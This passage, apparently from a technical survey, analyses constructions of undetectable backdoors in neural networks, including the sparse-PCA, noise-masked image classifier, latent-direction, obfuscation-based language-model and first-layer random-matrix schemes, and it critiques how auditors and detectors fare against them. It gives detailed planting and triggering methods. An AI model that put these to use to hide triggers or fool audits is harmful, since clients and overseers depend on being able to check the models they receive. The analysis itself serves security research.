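The honest training procedure is even simpler than the one for random Fourier features:

1. For each of $m$ hidden units, draw a weight vector $g_i$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers.
2. Average the outputs of all the units.
3. Use the training data to set a threshold $\tau$, and approve the input if the average exceeds it.

The finished network is

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(-\tau + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i, x\rangle)\right).$$

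The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $v$ of length 1 that has only $k$ non-zero coordinates, and draws the weight vectors from

$$g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; I_d + \theta v v^{\top}).$$

The backdoored network's weight vectors have variance $1+\theta$ along a sparse direction $v$ and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. The key is $v$, and the key holder activates the backdoor by adding $\lambda v$ to the input.

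The decision changes because a ReLU turns variance into a higher average. If a unit's sum is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the ReLU cuts off the negative half, and the average output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.40\sigma$. For an ordinary input of length 1, $\sigma$ is close to 1. A random sparse $v$ is nearly at right angles to most inputs, so after activation the variance of each sum is about

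$$1 + \lambda^2(1+\theta).$$

With $\theta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$ this is 7, and the average output rises from 0.40 to 1.06. If the threshold lies between these values, a refusal becomes an approval. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a one-way backdoor because it never turns an approval into a refusal.

The honest network, however, is a very weak classifier. Its output depends mainly on the length of the input. With 10,000 units, nearly every input of length 1 gets an average between 0.387 and 0.411, and the differences come mostly from the random draw. Goldwasser and colleagues present the network as a possible starting point for further training, and write that they did not try to optimise the construction.

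Most of the backdoor's effect also comes from making the input longer. In the example, adding a vector of length 2 to the input of a clean network would raise the average to 0.89. As with random Fourier features, an outsider who has the weights can do better than the key holder. They average all the weight vectors $g_i$ and shift the input in that direction, which raises every unit's sum on average. With $m = d$, a shift of 0.85 in this direction has the same effect as a shift of 2 along the key. This shift changes every coordinate a little. Even if the outsider changes only 100 of 10,000 coordinates, a shift of 2 gives an average of 1.21, compared with the key holder's 1.06.

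### How much extra variance stays hidden

The auditor's task is Sparse PCA detection, which means deciding whether $m$ vectors in $d$ dimensions come from $\mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$ or from $\mathcal{N}(0, I_d + \theta vv^{\top})$, where $v$ is an unknown $k$-sparse vector. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) describes how the difficulty depends on $\theta$. The table omits constant factors, and the example uses $d = m = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$.

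| Extra variance $\theta$ | In the example | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below $\sqrt{k\log d/m}$ | Below 0.3 | Nothing reliable, even with unlimited computation |
| Between the two limits | 0.3 to 1 | Detect it by a search that takes far too long |
| Above $k/\sqrt{m}$ | Above 1 | Detect it with known efficient algorithms |

In the middle range, the auditor could test every possible set of $k$ coordinates for extra variance, but the example has about $10^{242}$ such sets. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works in this range.

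The evidence that no efficient test for these backdoors exists comes from the planted clique problem, the search for a hidden group of mutual acquaintances. An auditor who tabulates how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together faces a similar search, because every pair among the $k$ secret coordinates is slightly more correlated than it should be. Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet gave an early reduction between the two problems in *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012). Earlier reductions turned each row of the acquaintance graph directly into a vector and lost some of the structure. Brennan and Bresler first convert the graph into a table of covariances, then generate Gaussian vectors that match the table.

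Suppose that planted groups are hard to find only when they have fewer than $N^{\alpha}$ of the $N$ people, for some $\alpha$ well below the conjectured ½. By the newer method, sparse PCA detection would still be hard all the way up to $\theta \approx k/\sqrt{m}$, as long as $k$ stays below about $m^{\alpha/3}$. A moderately better algorithm for planted clique would therefore leave the sparsest backdoors hidden. These backdoors have to be very sparse, though. Even with $\alpha = ½$, the limit for $m = 10{,}000$ is between four and five coordinates.

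Goldwasser and colleagues state the hardness more loosely, for $m$ proportional to $d$, $k = d^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha \le ½$, and any $\theta$ up to a constant. But a constant $\theta$ is too large for the backdoor to be undetectable. With $d = m = 10{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $\theta = 1$, an auditor can detect the backdoor by computing the variance of the weights in each coordinate. In a clean network, each variance is 1, with a sampling error of 0.014. In a backdoored network, the variance in the ten secret coordinates averages 1.1, about seven standard errors too high, while the largest chance deviation among 10,000 coordinates is about four standard errors. This test fails with $k = 100$, but an auditor who adds up the squares of all the weights still gets an advantage of about 28 percentage points.

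So $\theta$ has to shrink as the network grows, and it has to shrink faster when the key is sparser. A smaller $\theta$ makes activation more conspicuous, because the published claim requires $\lambda > 1/\theta$. With $k = 10$ in the example, $\theta$ must be below 0.1, and the key holder would have to add a vector more than ten times as long as the input.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one for the other 2022 backdoors. The proof shows only that the auditor's advantage is $o(1)$, meaning that it tends to zero at an unspecified rate as $d$ grows, not that it is negligible. For example, an advantage of $1/\log_2 d$ tends to zero but is still 7.5% at $d = 10{,}000$, and an auditor with a few hundred models from the same trainer could combine the results to reach a confident verdict. The proof cannot give a rate because it relies on the planted clique conjecture, which is stated without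 one.

### A sparse signal in a trained image classifier

The weights of clean trained networks have no known distribution to use as a reference. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Sarthak Choudhary and five colleagues, works around this problem by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights. In the paper's scenario, an attacker takes a finished image classifier, modifies it and uploads it to a public repository.

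An image classifier usually has a large encoder, which turns the picture into a list of $d$ numbers, followed by one or more fully connected layers, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before. The attack leaves the encoder alone:

1. The attacker picks a sparse direction $s$ in the encoder's output, with about $\sqrt{d}$ non-zero coordinates. They then search for a faint pattern that shifts the encoder's output along $s$ when added to any picture. The pattern, called the trigger, may change each colour value by up to 24 steps out of 255.
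2. In each hidden fully connected layer, they choose some of the units at random and add $\xi s$ to each one's weights, where $\xi$ is a random Gaussian number with variance $\sigma^2$. A triggered picture then excites the units with large positive $\xi$, and those units define the sparse direction for the next layer.
3. In the last layer, which has one unit per category, they give the largest $\xi$ to the category they want.
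4. They add independent Gaussian noise $\eta$ of variance $\tau^2$ to all the weights of every modified unit.

The noise makes the proof possible. If a unit's original weights were $w$, the backdoored weights are $w + \eta + \xi s$. Choudhary and colleagues compare these with $w + \eta$, the weights of a reference model that has the noise but no signal. When the auditor subtracts $w$ and divides by $\tau$, the results follow exactly the two distributions of Sparse PCA detection, with $\theta = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. An efficient auditor who could tell the two models apart would therefore solve that problem.

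This matters only if the reference model is harmless. If the noise changes every category's score by less than half the gap between the top two scores, the top category stays the same. In the experiments, the reference model's top category matched the original's on 97.2% to almost 100% of test pictures, and its accuracy was within a quarter of a percentage point of the original's.

The team tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and ViT-Small, a vision transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 types of German traffic sign). The last column shows how well the trigger worked after a defender trained the fully connected layers for 20 more passes over a few hundred clean pictures. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

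| Data and network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger succeeds | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | above 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Small | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | above 99 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN, ViT-Small | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
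| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB, ViT-Small | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The attack is strongest on the transformer, where it lowers accuracy by at most 1.4 points. On traffic signs, its success varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points, though an attacker can test several random directions and keep the best. Further training nearly removed the backdoor in two of the nine cases but barely weakened it in three others, so a defender could not rely on further training.

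### Detectors that reconstruct the trigger

Choudhary and colleagues ran three published detectors on their models. All three try to work backwards from the network to the trigger:

- Neural Cleanse searches, for each category, for the smallest change to the pixels that sends pictures there. It raises an alarm if one category needs a suspiciously small change.
- FeatureRE makes a similar search in the numbers inside the network, since a trigger spread over the whole picture may look simple there even if it doesn't in the pixels.
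- UNICORN trains a second network to generate the trigger, and searches in the pixels and the internal numbers at once.

For each detector, the researchers measured the difference between the share of backdoored models and the share of reference models that it flagged. The average absolute difference was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall. They describe this as close to the result of random guessing, which they wrongly expect to be zero. Random guessing would score higher because they tested only ten pairs of models in each setting and counted every difference as positive. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16.

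Adding up the verdicts over all nine settings gives a clearer picture:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, of 90 | Reference models flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did no better than chance at detecting backdoored models. FeatureRE flagged nearly every ConvNet and none of the other networks, so it was reacting to the type of network. UNICORN flagged almost twice as many backdoored models as clean ones, a gap unlikely to arise by chance, but it missed more than two thirds of the backdoored models.

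### The tested models are outside the theorem

Simply comparing the models' accuracy works better than all three detectors. On SVHN, the ResNet-18 reference model has 94.3% accuracy and the backdoored one has 85.2%. By the same sampling bound as before, about 1,100 labelled pictures are enough to tell two such models apart with less than a 1% chance of error. This should be impossible if the theorem applied, since even limiting a test's advantage to $o(1)$ rules out an efficient test that is nearly always right.

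The theorem doesn't apply because the signal is far too strong. It requires $\theta$ to be well below $k\sqrt{\log d/m}$, where $m$ is now the number of modified units. For ResNet-18 with ten categories, $d = 512$, $k = 22$ and $m = 10$, which puts the limit at about 17. According to the appendix of *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the values of $\theta$ for this network were 419 to 1,164 times $k$, or roughly 9,000 to 26,000, which is at least 500 times the limit. Choudhary and colleagues note that $\theta/k$ does not rise systematically with the size of the layer, and call this compatible with the theorem's asymptotic requirement, but a trend across three networks does not bring $\theta$ below the limit for ResNet-18.

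At this strength, an auditor who had the original weights could find the signal immediately by subtracting them from the weights under audit and looking for the direction that the ten differences share. At least about 95% of the squared difference would lie along $s$. The proof is meant to cover such an auditor, because it treats the original weights as known.

Getting $\theta$ below the limit would require a signal at least 23 times smaller or noise 23 times larger. A smaller signal weakens the trigger. The noise used moved ResNet-18's category scores by at most about 0.3 on 99% of pictures, while the average gap between the top two scores was 6.6 to 8.1. Noise 23 times larger would move some scores by 6 or more and change many decisions, so the reference model would no longer be a faithful copy of the original.

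The experiments also depart from the proof's conditions in two more technical ways. Brennan and Bresler prove hardness up to this limit only when $k$ is well below $\sqrt{m}$. With ten modified units, $\sqrt{m}$ is about 3, but the experiments used $k$ between 19 and 32. The proof also requires the coefficients $\xi$ to be independent of the original weights. In the experiments, the team gave the most negative coefficients to the categories whose original weights responded most strongly to $s$, to hold back the target's closest competitors. They argue that this makes no difference because the auditor doesn't know $s$. That may be true, but the reduction cannot reproduce such an assignment without access to $s$.

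So far, no single model is both covered by the theorem and open to the working attack, because the theorem concerns weak signals and the attack uses strong ones.

### Amplifying a direction the network already has

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, strengthen a direction that training produced instead of adding a random one. For example, a network that can tell deer from horses must already have an internal direction that separates them.

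Before training the network, the attacker inserts an extra layer just before the output layer. After training, the attacker records this layer's outputs for pictures of a source category, such as deer, and a target category, such as horses. The attacker then fits a flat boundary between the two groups, takes the direction perpendicular to it, and keeps only that direction's largest entries. The resulting sparse vector is the key $v$.

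To plant the backdoor, they multiply the layer's weights $W$ by a matrix:

$$\hat{W} = \frac{L}{\sigma}W, \qquad LL^{\top} = \sigma^2 I + \theta vv^{\top},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the trained weights. If the weights were independent Gaussian numbers, this would give them exactly the spiked distribution of the 2022 construction. They then merge the extra layer into the output layer by multiplying the two sets of weights together, so the delivered network has the standard architecture. Finally they search for a faint, blurred pattern that pushes source pictures along $v$ and across the boundary. This backdoor moves pictures from one chosen category to another, whereas Choudhary and colleagues' trigger works on pictures of any category.

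The team used ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images: blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. Over 16 combinations of network and category pair, the trigger worked on 85% to 100% of source pictures, with an average of 93%. The same triggers also worked on the clean networks 53% of the time on average, so the backdoor itself added about 40 points. Its share varied a great deal:

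| Network and pair | Trigger on clean network | Trigger on backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% |
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| Transformer, melanoma to dermatofibroma (skin lesions) | 52% | 97% |
| Transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% |

In the last case the trigger is an ordinary adversarial example, so planting the backdoor gained the attacker little. The comparison slightly favours the backdoor, because the team designed each trigger for the backdoored network and then tested it on the clean one.

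Eggen and colleagues also tried to disable the backdoor without knowing the trigger. They pruned the network (removed weights), clipped it (limited how large any weight could be) and added random noise to the weights, each time allowing accuracy to fall by at most about 5%. Afterwards the triggers still worked 88%, 82% and 83% of the time on average, and they conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. However, clipping removed most of the backdoor's effect in some individual tests. For one pair of blood cell types in ResNet-18, it reduced the trigger's success rate from 90% to 54%, compared with 49% in a clean network. For one pair of tissue types, it reduced the rate from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% in a clean network.

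Neural Cleanse did not find the target category in any of the 16 combinations. The team also tried SmoothInv, which averages the network's outputs over many noisy copies of a single picture and reconstructs a trigger for each possible target. A backdoor should make one target much easier to reach than the rest. But SmoothInv also found effective triggers for categories that were not the target, so it could not identify the real one, even though the team gave it pictures from the correct source category.

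### What counts as a clean model

The two groups disagree about what a backdoored model should be compared with. Eggen and colleagues object that Choudhary and colleagues prove indistinguishability only from a model with added noise, which no ordinary training procedure would produce. They also criticise the reliance on ReLU units, since many modern networks use smoother functions. This second criticism applies to the argument that the trigger's signal gets through the layers, but not to the hardness proof, which doesn't depend on the type of unit.

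Choudhary and colleagues anticipated the first objection, arguing that whether a model is backdoored depends on how it classifies inputs. The reference model classifies almost all inputs the same way as the original, so a sound detector must judge it clean. If no efficient detector can distinguish the reference model from the backdoored model, then an efficient detector that judges the first clean must also judge the second clean.

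This is a good argument against the claim that a detector can recognise backdoors in general. It has less force for a client, who only has to decide whether to accept the models they receive. If honest trainers never add Gaussian noise to their last layers, a client can reject every model that shows signs of it. Wrongly rejecting the reference models does no harm, because nobody ships them. The proof does not establish whether such noise is visible in trained weights, and neither group tested it. The client would be worse off if adding noise became normal practice, because honest trainers would then produce models from the reference distribution.

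Eggen and colleagues compare their model with an ordinarily trained one, which is the comparison a client cares about, but they don't prove that the backdoor is undetectable. The reduction from Sparse PCA requires a known weight distribution and a random key, and their construction has neither. They instead conjecture that for some settings no practical test can reject the hypothesis that the weights are clean, even if the auditor knows $\theta$ and the key. They don't specify the settings and acknowledge that they have no well-defined range for $\theta$.

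They reason that trained weights are already full of irregularities. In a square matrix of pure noise, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance range from 0 to 4 times the true variance, which hides a weak spike, and a value above that range could just as well come from something the network has learned. Experience with other detectors supports this. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, sensitive weight-based detectors may flag harmless outliers, while cautious ones can miss real backdoors. Comparing a model with a trusted clean copy is also inconclusive. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of language models, reports that harmless adaptation also leaves unusual differences in the weights.

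But this kind of hiding depends on the auditor lacking information, whereas the 2022 proofs depend on a computation being hard. Anyone with the network and some pictures of each category can estimate the key by fitting the same boundary, but they don't know how much variance honest training would have put along that direction. Eggen and colleagues therefore assume that the client cannot train clean models for comparison. A client who could train ten would have a reference distribution, and the conjecture would no longer apply. An outsider who estimates the key can also search for a trigger in the same way as the trainer, so the backdoor gives its owner little exclusive power.

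### Would the client notice the lost accuracy?

Both attacks can lower accuracy by several points. Choudhary and colleagues' attack lowered it by up to 9.1 points. Eggen and colleagues' attack lowered it by up to 9 points on ResNet-18, from 93% to 84% on tissue samples, though they describe the loss as negligible. On the transformers, the loss was at most 3 points and usually 1 or less.

A client can't recognize a loss of accuracy without knowing what the accuracy should have been. On CIFAR-10, a buyer who receives a ResNet-18 that is right 78.3% of the time can look up what others get, and Eggen and colleagues' clean version reached 94%. A bank has no published figures for its own loan applicants. If it asked for 85% and the model achieves 87%, it will accept the model without knowing that honest training would have given 94%. To find out, it would need a second model trained on the same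 data, either in-house or by a competitor of Snoogle.

A little further training can also reveal that a backdoor has lowered a model's accuracy. One pass over about 730 clean pictures raised the backdoored ResNet-18's accuracy on SVHN from 85.2% to 92.9%. Choudhary and colleagues warn that such a recovery creates a false sense of security, since the trigger may still work. But a model already trained on tens of thousands of pictures should not gain almost eight points from a few hundred more, and a client who sees such a jump has good reason to ask the trainer for an explanation.

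A careful trainer would avoid the loss of accuracy, for example by using a weaker signal. In a test on one pair of blood cell types, Eggen and colleagues found that $\theta = 0.05$ gave a 94% success rate with no measurable loss of accuracy, whereas $\theta = 1$ gave 100% and lowered accuracy by about 17 points. Another way is to do the further training before delivery. After one pass, Choudhary and colleagues' ConvNet on CIFAR-10 was back at 79.1% accuracy, about a point below the original, and its trigger still worked on more than 99% of pictures. The extra training would make the model less conspicuous, but its weights would no longer follow the distribution in the proof, so the theorem would no longer apply.

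## Backdoors by program obfuscation and by planted collisions

The white-box proofs so far cover networks with one hidden layer, or signals too weak to be useful in a trained network. Two other papers prove undetectability for deeper networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Alkis Kalavasis and five colleagues at Yale, covers any training method if the trainer scrambles the finished network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* leaves the network readable but restricts its architecture, and its backdoor does not flip decisions.

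### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An ideal obfuscator would scramble a program's code without changing its behaviour, so that people could learn nothing from the code that they couldn't learn by running the program. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. They proposed the weaker goal of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which requires only that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, their scrambled versions are computationally indistinguishable. Here the programs are Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that work on bits.

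*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a simple but very slow way to do this. The method lists all circuits of the same size as the original in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size give the same output, so the output doesn't reveal which one was the original. Getting a similar effect in polynomial time is harder, but in 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed that it is possible under assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded.

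Goldwasser and colleagues objected that a clean model and a backdoored one give different outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues answer this with an intermediate circuit that looks like the backdoored model but computes the same function as the clean one.

### From network to circuit and back

Their trainer works in five steps:

1. Train a network $f$ honestly. It takes $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 and returns another, such as the probability that an applicant will default.
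2. Convert $f$ into a Boolean circuit $C$ that reads the first $k$ binary digits of each input. If moving every input by at most $\delta$ moves the output by at most $L\delta$, this rounding changes the output by at most $L/2^k$.
3. Plant the backdoor. The first $k'$ digits of each number count as the message, and the lower digits are the hiding place for a trigger. The trainer adds a branch that checks the trigger and, if it is correct, returns a value $c$ of the trainer's choice.
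4. Obfuscate the circuit.
5. Convert the result back into a neural network.

An honest trainer does the same but skips step 3. To activate the backdoor, the key holder overwrites the lower digits, which changes each number by at most $2^{-k'}$. With $k' = 10$, that is less than 0.001.

The last step converts the obfuscated circuit into a ReLU network. Gates are easy to build from ReLU units, since AND is the smaller of two bits, OR is the larger, and $\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. Reading the input's binary digits is harder, because a ReLU network's output varies continuously while a digit jumps between 0 and 1. For example, the first binary digit after the point is 1 for 0.5 but 0 for any number just below it. For an input with $n$ coordinates, the converted network runs the circuit on $2n+1$ copies, each shifted by a slightly different amount, and returns the median of the results.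 A copy can give a wrong result only if one of its coordinates is almost exactly at a jump. The shifts are spaced so that each coordinate can cause an error in at most one copy, which leaves at least $n+1$ correct copies. For a picture with 784 pixels, the network contains 1,569 copies of the obfuscated circuit.

The published guarantee for this step assumes that neighbouring inputs get nearly equal outputs. A backdoored circuit breaks that assumption by design, because one wrong bit in the trigger switches the override off. The key holder can still activate the backdoor by submitting numbers with exactly $k$ binary digits, since all but one of the copies then read the intended bits.

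### A branch that may or may not open

The trigger has two parts, a seed and a signature. The seed belongs to a pseudorandom generator that stretches $\lambda$ random bits into $2\lambda$ bits, which no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. The trainer picks a secret seed $s^*$, computes $r = \mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$, and writes $r$ into the circuit along with a verification key. With $w$ for the message, $s$ for the seed in the lower digits and $\sigma$ for the signature next to it, the backdoored circuit is

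$$\tilde{C}(w, s, \sigma) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } \mathrm{PRG}(s) = r \text{ and } \mathrm{Verify}(\mathsf{vk}, w, \sigma) \text{ accepts,} \\ C(w) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first of two steps in the proof of white-box undetectability replaces $r$ with a truly random string of $2\lambda$ bits. An auditor who noticed the change could distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones, which the generator's security rules out. There are only $2^\lambda$ seeds for $2^{2\lambda}$ strings, so a random $r$ almost certainly has no seed. For $\lambda = 128$, the chance that it has one is at most $2^{-128}$. Without a seed, the branch can never run, so the circuit computes exactly the same function as $C$.

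Second, apply iO. The circuit with the dead branch and the clean circuit give the same output on every input, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. It follows that the backdoored network is indistinguishable from the honest one, even to an auditor with every weight. (The published proof has a slip here. It applies the generator to the random string a second time, but comparing with $r$ itself, as above, makes the argument work.)

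Kalavasis and colleagues explain why a hard problem such as SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, can't replace the generator. The backdoored model would contain a solvable formula and the honest model an unsolvable one. Undetectability would require the formulas the trainer generates to be hard, but SAT is only believed to be hard in the worst case.

The signature check would not be enough alone either. Every verification key has valid signatures, so some input could always reach a branch guarded only by a signature. The check is there to make the backdoor non-replicable, since all customers receive the same seed. This is the first construction to be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that the 2022 paper left open.

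The proof also requires the honest trainer to pad the clean circuit with idle gates until it is as large as the backdoored one, a step the paper doesn't mention. iO hides differences only between circuits of equal size, and the extra branch makes the backdoored circuit bigger. Without the padding, an auditor who knew how big the network should be could detect the backdoor by counting units.

### The honest model has to be scrambled too

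The theorem compares an obfuscated clean network with an obfuscated backdoored one. Kalavasis and colleagues call the clean version the "honest obfuscated pipeline" and argue that providers have good reasons to use it. Weights can reveal training data, and they give away a company's methods to competitors. They point out that Microsoft distributes Office as machine code without the source code. A provider with a good obfuscator could let clients run a model on their own computers and still keep its design secret.

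The argument is reasonable as a forecast, but no provider ships networks of this kind today. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa object that the honest models are contrived, since each must contain an obfuscated circuit. As long as no honest provider sells obfuscated networks, a client loses nothing by refusing them. A provider that wants secrecy can already keep the model on its own servers and answer queries. The client then has only black-box access, so the much simpler signature-based backdoor is enough. Obfuscation makes a difference only when a client insists on having the weights but agrees to receive them in unreadable form.

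It is also far beyond present technology. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removes a major bottleneck in earlier schemes and estimates that its version of that step is at least $2^{118}$ times faster. The step now accounts for less than $10^{-31}$ percent of the estimated time to run an obfuscated program, so even if it took only a nanosecond, running the program once would take more than 30 quadrillion years.

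Other work is at a similarly early stage. PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap from a cryptography group at the Ethereum Foundation, set a 2026 target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 6,272 bits. In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first practical demonstration of iO, on C-17, a standard test circuit with six gates. Their method depends on a tamper-proof chip that stores a secret key, so it would not produce a file of weights that a client could inspect. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) worked out the circuits for a scheme whose security needs iO, but left out the obfuscation because even the most efficient method needed too many computing resources.

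Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They leave open whether a weaker tool than iO would be enough, and whether practical but unproven obfuscation methods could replace it. The second possibility is more worrying for a client because a trainer who only wants to avoid being caught doesn't need a proof.

### The same method for language models

Language models take text, which has no low-order digits to overwrite. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume a steganographic function, a way of hiding a bit string in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. The delivered network contains two complete language models, an honest one and a malicious one, and the malicious one produces the output when the right seed is hidden in the prompt.

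The paper illustrates how to hide bits in text with deliberate typos, where a normal spelling stands for 0 and a misspelling for 1. A 128-bit seed would need 128 words with a usable typo, and about 64 would be misspelled, so a real attacker would want a less noticeable encoding. This version has no signature check, and the paper leaves non-replicability for language models to future work.

*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) instead builds cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights, so that no efficient attacker can find a working trigger, even with access to the weights. However, Eggen and colleagues note that this falls short of full white-box undetectability.

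### A direction that the first layer ignores

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, needs no obfuscation. As with random Fourier features, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer and does everything else honestly. The network has to meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the $n$ inputs by an $m \times n$ matrix $A$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. Training leaves $A$ unchanged. Random compression of this kind is a common way to shrink data, because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs.
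2. The remaining layers, taken together as a function $g$, are bi-Lipschitz. This means that $\alpha\|u-v\| \le \|g(u)-g(v)\| \le \beta\|u-v\|$ for some positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so $g$ can neither stretch nor shrink a distance too much. Ordinary ReLU units break this rule because they turn every negative number into zero. Leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope instead, satisfy it.
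3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The trainer draws the secret first and then builds the matrix around it:

1. Draw a vector $z$ of $n$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a coin.
2. For each row, draw a number $b_i$ from a bell curve of variance $n$, restricted to values within $\kappa\sqrt{n}$ of zero, where $\kappa$ is about $2^{-n/m}$.
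3. Draw an ordinary Gaussian vector $g_i$ and correct it along $z$, so that the row becomes
$$a_i = g_i + \frac{b_i - \langle g_i, z\rangle}{n}\, z.$$

Since $\langle z, z\rangle = n$, the inner product of $a_i$ and $z$ is $b_i$. Every entry of $Az$ is therefore tiny, and $A(x+z) = Ax + Az$ is almost the same as $Ax$. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds $z$ to the input $x$, and the later layers receive almost the same numbers as they would for $x$ alone.

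For images of 28 by 28 pixels, $n = 784$. If $m = 49$, then $n/m = 16$ and, ignoring constants, $\kappa = 2^{-16}$. The inner product of $z$ with an honest row typically has a magnitude of about 28. The correction reduces this to below 0.0005 and changes each weight by only about 0.036, compared with a typical weight of about 1.

Adding the key $z$ changes all 784 pixels by one brightness step each but moves the first layer's output by a distance of at most 0.003, whereas changing a single pixel by one step moves the output by about 7.

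### Why counting solutions settles the distance

The corrected rows are not quite Gaussian. Let $N(A)$ be the number of $\pm1$ vectors that a matrix $A$ compresses as strongly as the key. The sampler starts from a random $z$, so it can reach a matrix with twice as many of these vectors in twice as many ways. The backdoored distribution is therefore the honest one multiplied by $N(A)$ and rescaled. If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the two would be identical, and in general their distance depends on how much that number varies. Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total variation distance, which is the largest advantage that any auditor can have, by

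$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln \frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2}}.$$

To compute $\mathbb{E}[N^2]$, take pairs of $\pm1$ vectors and ask how likely one matrix is to compress both. If the two are at right angles, the events are independent. Random pairs are slightly off, with a correlation $\rho$ whose square averages $1/n$. Each row then raises the joint probability by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and all $m$ rows together raise it by about $e^{m\rho^2/2}$. The ratio under the logarithm comes to roughly $1 + m/2n$, so the distance is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. (The theorem has an additional logarithmic factor.)

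For the example, $\sqrt{49/784} = 0.25$. Keeping the constants in the calculation just sketched gives a smaller bound of 0.13.

That calculation assumes that solutions are plentiful, which depends heavily on a constant factor in $\kappa$. An honest matrix has about $2^n(0.8\kappa)^m$ solutions on average. With $\kappa$ exactly $2^{-16}$, this is 0.00002, so hardly any honest matrix has even one. With $\kappa$ twice as large, it is about nine billion. In the second case, an auditor with unlimited computing power could find the key by trying every vector, but would also find billions of similar solutions, as in an honest matrix, so finding the key would not prove that anyone had planted it.

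The undetectability is weaker than in the 2022 constructions in one respect, because the auditor's advantage is small but not negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues give a quick test that adds up the squares of all the weights, and its advantage is of the best possible order. In the example, the honest total averages 38,416, with a standard deviation of 277. Planting the backdoor lowers the average by about 49, which gives an auditor an advantage of about seven percentage points. This is of little use with a single model, but by the usual formula for comparing averages, an auditor with about 700 models from one trainer, each with a fresh key, could tell an honest trainer from a dishonest one with a 1% chance of error.

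### The strength of a backdoor

A secret direction is worth having only if other people can't find one as good. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* measures this with the backdoor's strength. For a model $M$ and key $z$, it is

$$\mathrm{bs}(M; z) = \frac{\text{smallest } \|M(x') - M(x)\| \text{ that an efficient outsider can achieve}}{\text{largest } \|M(x+z) - M(x)\| \text{ over all inputs } x}.$$

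The outsider may choose any two different inputs $x$ and $x'$, while the key holder has to succeed on every input. Because this comparison favors the outsider, a strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder a power nobody else has. The backdoor for random Fourier features has a strength below 1, so it fails this standard.

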